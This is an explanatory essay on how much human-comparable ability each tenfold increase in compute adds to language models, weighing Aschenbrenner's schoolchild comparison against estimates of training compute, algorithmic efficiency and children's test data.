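# How Much Human Ability Each Tenfold Increase in Compute Adds to Language Models

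## What the claim says and why forecasters use it

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Since about 2019, the ability of these models has risen along with the amount of computation companies use to train them. Some forecasters estimate how much human ability a model gains with each tenfold increase in training computation, then use that estimate to guess what further tenfold increases would bring.

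The best-known version compares OpenAI's GPT models with children. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He estimated that "effective compute", the computation used in training adjusted upward for better methods, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner granted that the comparison with children is highly imperfect, but he still expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027.

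Together the two statements make a fraction, with ability on top and compute underneath:

ability rate = human ability gained ÷ orders of magnitude of effective compute

By Aschenbrenner's numbers, models took about five OOMs to go from preschooler to high-schooler level, so each OOM accounted for roughly a fifth of that gain. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, prefers instead to measure gains in standard deviations of human ability, and guesses that each OOM adds slightly more than one.

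A tenfold increase in compute can be hard to notice in use. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who remembered a hackathon where participants looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear "slam dunk" examples were difficult to find. Karpathy had that experience in mind when he approached GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

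### Generations, FLOP and the logarithmic scale

A model generation has no technical definition but loosely means a major version number. OpenAI long attached a rough quantity to it. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote a member of OpenAI's team on "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", which is two OOMs. GPT-5 broke this pattern because OpenAI probably trained it on less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Version numbers are therefore an unreliable way to count OOMs of compute.

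Analysts measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends mostly on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute equals six times the parameters times the tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-3 that Aschenbrenner takes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

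Numbers this far apart fit only on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Tenfold growth is one order of magnitude (OOM), threefold is about half an OOM, thirtyfold is about one and a half, and a hundredfold is two. The OOMs of successive increases add up, so a threefold increase followed by a thirtyfold one comes to about two OOMs.

A constant ability rate means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, but each gain costs more than the last. If the first tenfold increase takes the cost of a training run from $1 million to $10 million, the fifth takes it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Better methods can reduce the cost of each gain, so forecasters count them as well as raw compute.

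### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain. For example, suppose a laboratory in 2020 needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain level of performance. By 2023, with better algorithms and cleaner data, it can reach the same level with a fifth of that, an efficiency gain of 5. If it then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, its effective compute is 5 × 2 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Physical compute has grown 20-fold (1.3 OOMs), efficiency fivefold (0.7 OOMs) and effective compute a hundredfold (2 OOMs).

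Researchers have to infer the efficiency gain from the record of past models. Ho and colleagues did so with about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of scale would remove. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. To represent progress in methods, Ho and colleagues let N and D each grow by a fixed percentage a year. The equation therefore treats a later model as though it had more parameters and more text than it really has, and they calculate its effective compute from those inflated figures. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every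 eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months is about 0.45 OOMs a year, close to the 0.5 in Aschenbrenner's count.

That estimate is very uncertain and covers only pretraining. For all of training, Epoch AI later gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold (0.3 to 1.7 OOMs). Some techniques also do not fit the definition neatly. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of thirtyfold or more if the teacher's training is not counted, but the method requires a teacher that has already been trained.

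By definition, a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute performs as well as the old method would have with 10²⁵ real FLOP. The ability rate therefore describes how much better the old method would become with ten times the compute. The historical record rarely shows this directly. As Epoch AI points out, data on released models do not show how well GPT-4 would have performed if OpenAI had scaled it up tenfold with the techniques of its day.

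### Pretraining, post-training and inference

A compute count also depends on which phases of a model's life it includes. In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss at the end of pretraining (or perplexity, the same quantity in another form) measures how well the raw model predicts. Post-training follows. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Inference, the use of the finished model, also consumes compute, and much more of it when the model reasons at length before answering.

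For years, analysts could treat training compute as pretraining compute with little error. According to Epoch AI, most language models received about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training until new methods for training reasoning models arrived around September 2024.

Aschenbrenner's 4.5 to 6 OOMs likewise describe base models, which have only been pretrained. He listed the gains from post-training, step-by-step reasoning, tools and longer context separately, as "unhobbling", and conceded that they are hard to measure on the same scale. But the GPT-4 that impressed people was a post-trained chatbot, so the top of the fraction may include gains from post-training that the OOMs on the bottom don't count.

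Figures from OpenAI suggest how large that mismatch can become. In November 2026, its chief scientist released pretraining results for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference in these results between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change in how the models split text into tokens may make the comparison somewhat less exact.

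### Percentiles and standard deviations

Ability, the numerator of the fraction, also needs a unit. School stages are easy to picture but imprecise, so some forecasters use exams that many people have taken. A percentile is the share of test-takers who scored lower, so someone at the 84th percentile did better than 84% of them.

Percentiles bunch up near the top. The gap between the 98th and the 99.9th looks tiny next to the gap between the 50th and the 84th, although far fewer people can cross it. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a population, stretches the top out again. If scores follow a bell curve, both of those gaps are one SD wide. Greenblatt illustrates the scale with a profession of two million people:

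| SDs above the median | Percentile | Approximate rank among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 84th | 300,000 |
| 2 | 98th | 50,000 |
| 3 | 99.9th | 2,700 |
| 4 | above 99.99th | 63 |
| 5 | beyond the last person | just above the best |

Standard deviations also appeal to people forecasting very capable AI because a bell curve has no upper end. Percentiles stop at 100, but a forecaster can still write "11 SDs above the median" even though no such person has ever lived. The phrase may not describe a definite amount of ability, however.

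### Why forecasters need a conversion

Forecasters use the rate mainly to predict takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. These forecasts commonly begin when AI systems take over AI research itself. The forecaster estimates how much faster research would then go and multiplies that by the historical pace. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner supposes that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, which is five OOMs at the historical pace of 0.5 a year. Greenblatt's median for the first year after full automation is about six OOMs. Others are more doubtful. Epoch AI's essay puts the chance of five OOMs of software progress in one year at something like 15%.

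These are all amounts of effective compute. To estimate what the resulting systems could do, a forecaster also needs the ability rate, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. Six OOMs would add 3 SDs of ability at half an SD per OOM, but 12 SDs at two SDs per OOM. Two people could therefore agree completely about the speed of automated research and still disagree about whether it leads to somewhat better scientists or to systems with no human counterpart.

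Nobody has measured the conversion above the human range, where takeoff forecasts apply it. Some systems exceed every human in a particular domain, as programs for the board game Go have for years. Language models have also begun to produce original science. OpenAI reports groundbreaking results in mathematics from one of its recent models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But these achievements can't be placed on a human scale, because there are no more able people to compare them with. So forecasters take the rate from the generations that can be compared with humans, GPT-2 to GPT-4 and their successors, and extrapolate it upward.

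Policy also relies on treating compute or loss as a measure of ability. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", which makes sense only if compute is a fair proxy for ability. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he was proposing that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such a limit restrains ability only as far as loss tracks it, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much ability rises without a change in loss, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models. If the same held for the leading closed models,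 which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

A borrowed rate can mislead in three ways. First, the compute count may be wrong, because efficiency gains depend on scale. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), switching from an older architecture to a modern one cut the compute needed about sixfold in a very small training run and 26-fold in one thirty times larger. Second, the ability scale may be uneven, because the step from preschooler to elementary schooler may not contain as much ability as the step from there to high-schooler, and one SD may not be the same amount everywhere. Third, the rate may change as training methods change and models exceed the range of human ability. Related trends have already changed; *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,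 2026) describes how OpenAI's pretraining loss began in early 2026 to fall about seven times faster per year than it had from 2022 through 2025.

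## The comparison with schoolchildren, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner published the school-age comparison in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a little over a year after GPT-4's release. Some commentators had begun to say that progress in deep learning was stalling. He disagreed, and used the comparison to remind readers how much models had improved in four years and how soon they might improve by as much again.

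### The evidence behind the labels

Aschenbrenner chose each label by what had impressed people when the model came out. In 2019, people were impressed that GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, though the sample was hand-picked, and answer very easy questions about a passage. It could barely count to five without a mistake. When asked for its ten favourite animals, it once included "Frog with large leaves, hopefully black" and "Zebra and many other pea bugs". In OpenAI's tests, its summaries of articles only just beat three sentences picked at random from the same article. Aschenbrenner thought all this would have been impressive for a preschooler.

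GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting. It stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic, wrote simple poems and code, and could use a made-up word in a new sentence. Aschenbrenner compared the original 2020 model, not the much improved GPT-3.5 that followed, to an elementary schooler.

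Aschenbrenner had better evidence for GPT-4, which could write and debug fairly complicated code and solve difficult problems from high-school maths competitions. He also wrote that it beat the vast majority of high-schoolers on exams from the SAT, a US college admissions test, to Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover introductory college material. GPT-3.5, less than a year older, had scored well below the median human on many of these tests.

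The exams are the only part of his comparison in which a model and students answered the same questions, and the results vary more than he suggested. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reprints OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 2 out of 5 on AP English Language and Composition, between the 14th and 44th percentiles. GPT-4 also did worse on tests with less material to learn from, such as the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. It solved only about 20% of a set of maths problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

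Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed". He also called GPT-4 "somewhat uneven", much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. But he thought the raw intelligence was mostly there, and he blamed most of the failures on what he called hobbling, meaning obvious handicaps such as having to answer without working the problem through. This defence makes the high-schooler label hard to test, because if GPT-4's successes show high-school ability and its failures only show handicaps, no exam result can count against the label.

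### The compute sum and the forecast

For training compute, Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He summarised the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or roughly 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (The lowest figure for GPT-4 would make it only 2,000-fold.)

He then added 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms, a figure that other researchers dispute. His usual trend of half an OOM a year would give 2 OOMs over four years. But GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress should count. He therefore treated 1 OOM as a conservative lower bound. Since nearly all of the algorithmic gain came after GPT-3, his total splits unevenly between the generations:

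| Step | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 2 OOMs | about 0 | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1.5–2 OOMs | 1–2 OOMs | 2.5–4 OOMs |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5–4 OOMs | 1–2 OOMs | 4.5–6 OOMs |

Unhobbling came on top of this, uncounted.

For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected 2 or perhaps 3 more OOMs of training compute and 1 to 3 of algorithmic efficiency, for a total of 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5. He reasoned that if 5 OOMs had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, 5 more would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. He expected further unhobbling to make them less like chatbots and more like remote colleagues who can work alone for weeks. He warned that the error bars were large, and that progress could stall if developers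 ran out of text to train on. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, about a year from now.

### Years of development per OOM

Aschenbrenner never stated a rate in years of child development per OOM, but his figures imply one if each of his labels is given an age. If a preschooler is 4 and a smart high-schooler is 17, models gained 13 years over 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or 2.2 to 2.9 years per OOM. These ages and the arithmetic are not his. He came closest when he remarked that AI was progressing at roughly three times the pace of child development, which is the same 13 years divided by four calendar years.

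At this rate, 5 more OOMs would add 11 to 14 years, making the 17-year-old about 30. Most people that age don't have doctorates. To get from "smart high-schooler" to "expert", a person has to be unusually able and specialise, as well as grow older. The comparison had already started to include ability as well as age, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 were matched with an ordinary preschooler and an ordinary elementary schooler, but GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler.

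The result also depends on the ages. With a preschooler of 3 and a high-schooler of 18, the rate is 2.5 to 3.3 years per OOM. With 5 and 15 it is 1.7 to 2.2. The split between the generations is more sensitive still, because "elementary schooler" covers about six years of childhood. Keeping GPT-2 at 4 and GPT-4 at 17, the rates are:

| Assumed age of GPT-3 | Years per OOM, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Years per OOM, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
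|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.8–4.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.3–3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.8–2.8 |

If GPT-3 was like a first-grader, each tenfold increase in compute added far more ability between GPT-3 and GPT-4 than between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but if it was like a fifth-grader, each increase added less. The rate was constant only if GPT-3 was like a child between 8 and 10 years old, and Aschenbrenner's description of it isn't precise enough to settle whether it was.

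Senior people at OpenAI have placed the same models differently. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. A year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert, according to the BBC's report on GPT-5's launch, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. GPT-3 has therefore been compared to a toddler, an elementary schooler and a high-school student. If the toddler is 2, Murati's comparison implies 3.8 to 6 years per OOM between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the high-school and college students are 16 and 20, Altman's implies 1 to 1.6. Some of the gap may come from different versions of GPT-3,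 but both calculations use the same compute figures.

### How much children learn in a year

Even if everyone agreed on the ages, a year of development is not a fixed amount of ability. Education researchers have measured how much it varies. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, used the national samples for seven standardised reading tests and six maths tests. For each pair of neighbouring grades they took the difference between the average scores and divided it by the spread of scores among pupils in those grades. The result is a year's learning in SDs:

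| Transition, spring to spring | Reading gain (SDs) | Maths gain (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In reading, students make about 25 times as much measured progress in the year after kindergarten as in the last year of high school, when the gain is within the margin of error. More than half of the progress between kindergarten and grade 12 comes by the end of grade 3. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in science and social studies. *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* (Scammacca, Fall and Roberts, 2015) shows that yearly growth also declines among the lowest-scoring students.

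This doesn't prove that teenagers learn almost nothing. Hill and colleagues warn that the tests for older grades may not match what those grades study, so a student who spends the year on calculus might gain little on a general maths test. Weaker students also drop out, which changes the mix of students being compared. And because the gains are divided by the spread of pupils' scores, they would shrink if that spread widened with age, even if pupils kept learning at the same rate.

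Still, the choice of unit can reverse the trend in the models. Suppose again that GPT-3 was like a child of 8, near the end of second grade. Measured in years, the gain per OOM rose from 2.0 before GPT-3 to between 2.3 and 3.6 after it, but measured in SDs it probably fell. Children gain about 2.5 SDs in reading and 2.2 in maths between the end of kindergarten and the end of second grade. Spread over the 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-3, that is 1.1 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, but it leaves out the two preschool years, which these tests don't cover. If each of those years added as much as the year after kindergarten, the figure would pass 2. From the end of second grade to the end of eleventh, children gain about 2.8 SDs in reading and 3.6 in maths, which is 0.7 to 1.4 per OOM over the 2.5 to 4 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

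The shrinking gains also complicate the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school, but by age 17 the growth that these tests measure has nearly stopped. Experts differ from good high-school students mostly in specialised knowledge and practice, and no school test shows whether that gap is as large as the one between preschool and high school.

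### Language models on tests made for children

Aschenbrenner's critics also objected to placing models and children on one scale. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, called the high-schooler label the first "leap of faith" in the argument. He pointed out that high-schoolers could do many jobs that the models of the time could not, and that models made mistakes nobody expects of a teenager, such as inventing court cases for a legal brief or recommending glue as a pizza ingredient. Models could also write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do. Some of his examples date from the models of 2024, but his broader point is that a single scale hides how much the skills of models and high-schoolers differ.

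Researchers can check this by giving models the tests that psychologists and clinicians give to children. *HumBEL* (Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani, 2023) comes closest to measuring a model's "age" directly. Gates, a speech-language pathologist, gave two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family parts of a clinical language exam for people aged 5 to 21. The exam's norms convert a score into the age at which it is typical. InstructGPT, the older model, repeated sentences at least as well as a typical 21-year-old. When asked which two of three or four words go together best, it scored at the level of a 3- to 6-year-old, depending on how the question was phrased. On the social use of language it scored below a 3-year-old, although the exam also gives credit for things a text model can't do, such as gestures.

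The word-pair result shows why the ages are so odd. The exam starts with easy pairs and stops after four wrong answers in a row, on the assumption that a child who fails those would fail the harder ones too. InstructGPT missed easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" but answered hard ones such as "copious" and "teem" correctly. When Gates ignored the stopping rule, InstructGPT's age rose to between 7 and 9. ChatGPT, the newer model, reached 14 years and 7 months on the same task but still scored below 3 on social use. Sicilia and colleagues caution against reading any of these numbers as a model's intellectual age.

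Other tests have given equally mixed results. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) describes classic child-development experiments adapted for LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA answered questions about social situations and simple morality much as children do. Its answers about objects, other people's beliefs and especially cause and effect differed greatly from young children's.

Newer and larger models still have uneven abilities. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3, released well after GPT-4, answered every maths item correctly in one part of the analysis. But all the models did about as well as guessing on mental rotation, which means telling a turned shape from its mirror image. The best models also had trouble with matrix reasoning, which means completing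 a pattern of pictures. Aschenbrenner's evidence was mostly about text and code, so poor spatial reasoning doesn't refute him directly, but it does mean that a model two years past the "smart high-schooler" stage could fail a task designed for primary-school children.

### Post-training in the numerator

Aschenbrenner's OOMs leave out post-training, although he judged GPT-4 mostly by what the finished chatbot could do. A comparison with children shows how much post-training can matter. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) tested 11 models and 73 children aged 7 to 10 in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. In one task, Sally puts a ball in a box, Anne moves the ball while Sally is away, and the child or model has to say where Sally will look for it.

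Averaged over all the tests, none of the four base models reached the children's level, even though van Duijn and colleagues had reworded the questions as sentences to complete, the format that suits such models. One of the four was the original GPT-3, which Aschenbrenner compared to an elementary schooler. GPT-4 did best by a clear margin. All the models that approached or passed the children were large and had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that rewards helpful answers to requests.

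The children's scores were fairly easy to beat, because the younger children had to read on a screen and type explanations, and did worse than children their age usually do. Even so, GPT-4 wasn't consistently ahead, and it scored well below the children on an entirely new story the researchers wrote, which required reasoning about what one character thinks another believes. Still, the study suggests that post-training did a good deal to make the later models perform like older children.

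Aschenbrenner gave an example in which the base model stayed the same. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and later post-training and tools raised that to nearly 40%. His OOMs don't include any of this improvement.

An Epoch AI survey he cited found that techniques of this kind are typically worth a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in effective compute on many benchmarks, or about 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. Adding that to the denominator gives 5.2 to 7.5 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and lowers the rate from 2.2–2.9 years per OOM to 1.7–2.5. The correction is crude, because the value of a technique varies with the task and the gains from several techniques may not simply add up. But leaving out unhobbling overstates how much each OOM of base-model compute contributed.

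### Whether the labels need to be accurate

Aschenbrenner called his extrapolation rough and qualitative, so a defender of the comparison could reply that it was never a measurement. On this reading, the labels only have to rank the models correctly and give a sense of how far apart they are, and the odd ages on a clinical exam don't matter.

There is good evidence that later models rank above earlier ones. Murati and Altman disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what age of child GPT-3 was comparable to, but all three placed GPT-4 well above it. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave 29 models a 20-item written test and rated the answers by stage of psychological development. Newer and larger models tended to rate higher, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, was near the bottom at stage 2. Across all 29, the leading models averaged 3.97 and the smaller,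 faster ones 3.55.

Tan and colleagues found that in maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models tended to make the same mistakes as less able children, who were often younger, while the largest models erred more like abler children. If this holds more widely, calling a model "younger" or "older" is more than a figure of speech for some skills. However, the match was loose on individual questions, with children relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

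The labels also correctly indicate a large difference in ability between a model that loses track of a list of animals and one that passes college-level exams. About five OOMs of effective compute separate the two. Someone who only wants to know whether a few more OOMs could matter a great deal has enough reason to think so.

But Aschenbrenner forecast a jump of a particular size, and the order of the models isn't enough to support that. His labels fit whether GPT-3 resembles a child of 6 or of 10, and either age puts it between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The return on each OOM rises steeply if the age is 6, however, and falls if it is 10. A forecaster who extended the rising trend would expect far more from the next five OOMs than one who extended the falling trend.

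## How much compute separates the generations

The labels for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 give only a vague idea of how much ability each generation gained. Compute is a measurable quantity, but OpenAI disclosed enough to calculate it only for GPT-3. Outsiders have had to infer it for GPT-2 and GPT-4, and their adjustments for better methods are even less certain.

### Training compute, disclosed and inferred

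OpenAI reported that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard approximation. OpenAI published GPT-2's size but not the length of its training run, so the usual figure of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP is an estimate.

OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that training used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 performs at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips could have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. Large runs usually reach a third to a half of the maximum. A third gives 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is also the estimate in Epoch AI's list of the largest models.

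Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch got this figure by fitting a curve to the test scores of models whose compute is known, then reading off how much compute GPT-4.5's scores would normally take. When Epoch tried the method on models with known compute, it missed by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of full speed, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. Karpathy's figure of ten times fits the hardware estimate better than the score-based one. The score-based estimate also can't be used to measure how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds, because Epoch had to assume how much scores rise with compute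 to produce it.

No one has a firm figure for GPT-5's training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built it on the same base model as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If so, GPT-5 had between half and 2.4 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, plus whatever reinforcement learning added. That would not be unusual, since Epoch found that most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the very largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Some of those largest runs produced models no better than their rivals.

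Model size is also a poor guide to compute. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from GPT-4o's price and speed that it has around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Developers had begun to train smaller models on more text, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users.

There is less evidence for 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assigns 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5 too. Another, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, puts the best deployed models at only 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

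| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | −3.7 | Inferred; OpenAI published only the size |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | −1.8 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 | Inferred from leaked hardware details |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.6–5.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 to 1.4 | Inferred from scores (low end) or hardware |
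| GPT-5 (2025) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Perhaps 0 to 0.5 | Inferred from its likely base model |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 | Inferred |
| Largest 2026 models | 0.2–1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 to 1.8 | Inferred by forum writers |

All these figures cover only the final training run. They leave out experiments and the compute of any larger model that produced training data for a smaller one.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

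If GPT-5 took hardly more compute than GPT-4, almost all of the difference in effective compute between them must come from better methods and data. To measure that contribution, researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because newer models tend to have both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do it in steps. They first combine each model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Then they assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

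C = k ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The slope k measures how much C rises with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b represents the quality of the methods and data.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family has four models of different sizes that share one training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The slopes for the three families were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Subtracting the contribution of compute from each leading model's score leaves a remainder, b, which rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

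The estimate depends heavily on a dozen models. If LLaMA 3.1's shallow slope of 0.12 is right, compute explains less of the progress and methods must explain more, so the estimate rises to twentyfold a year. Using LLaMA 2's slope instead gives fourfold a year.

The slope also shows how much ability each OOM adds, although in points that have no obvious human meaning. One OOM multiplies F by ten, which adds k × ln 10, or 0.39 points, to the score.

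### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's older figure of about half an order of magnitude a year covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from post-training. The 2024 study behind it also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argues that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

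The highest estimates come from measuring "catch-up" progress. The researcher picks a level of capability that some model has already reached, looks for later models that reached it with less compute, and draws a line through them. Scher (2025) used this method and found that the compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, or 1.3 OOMs, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

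Part of the gap arises because a latecomer can catch up more easily by distilling a larger model that already exists. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for old capabilities but doesn't create new ones. Later models may also have been trained on material resembling the tests, or on the test questions themselves, which is called contamination. Many later models also reason at length before answering, so they use at inference some of the compute they saved in training.

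*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the distinction between leaders and latecomers. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. The paper also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability, which makes Whitfill's objection hard to dismiss.

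An online critic raised a further objection, suspecting that Scher's estimate depended on Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The developers of both models had supposedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any other developer look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell from about 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still distrusted the method, because its results for individual capability levels ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year, so by then the two were not far apart on catch-up. Neither figure measures how fast the frontier itself gains efficiency.

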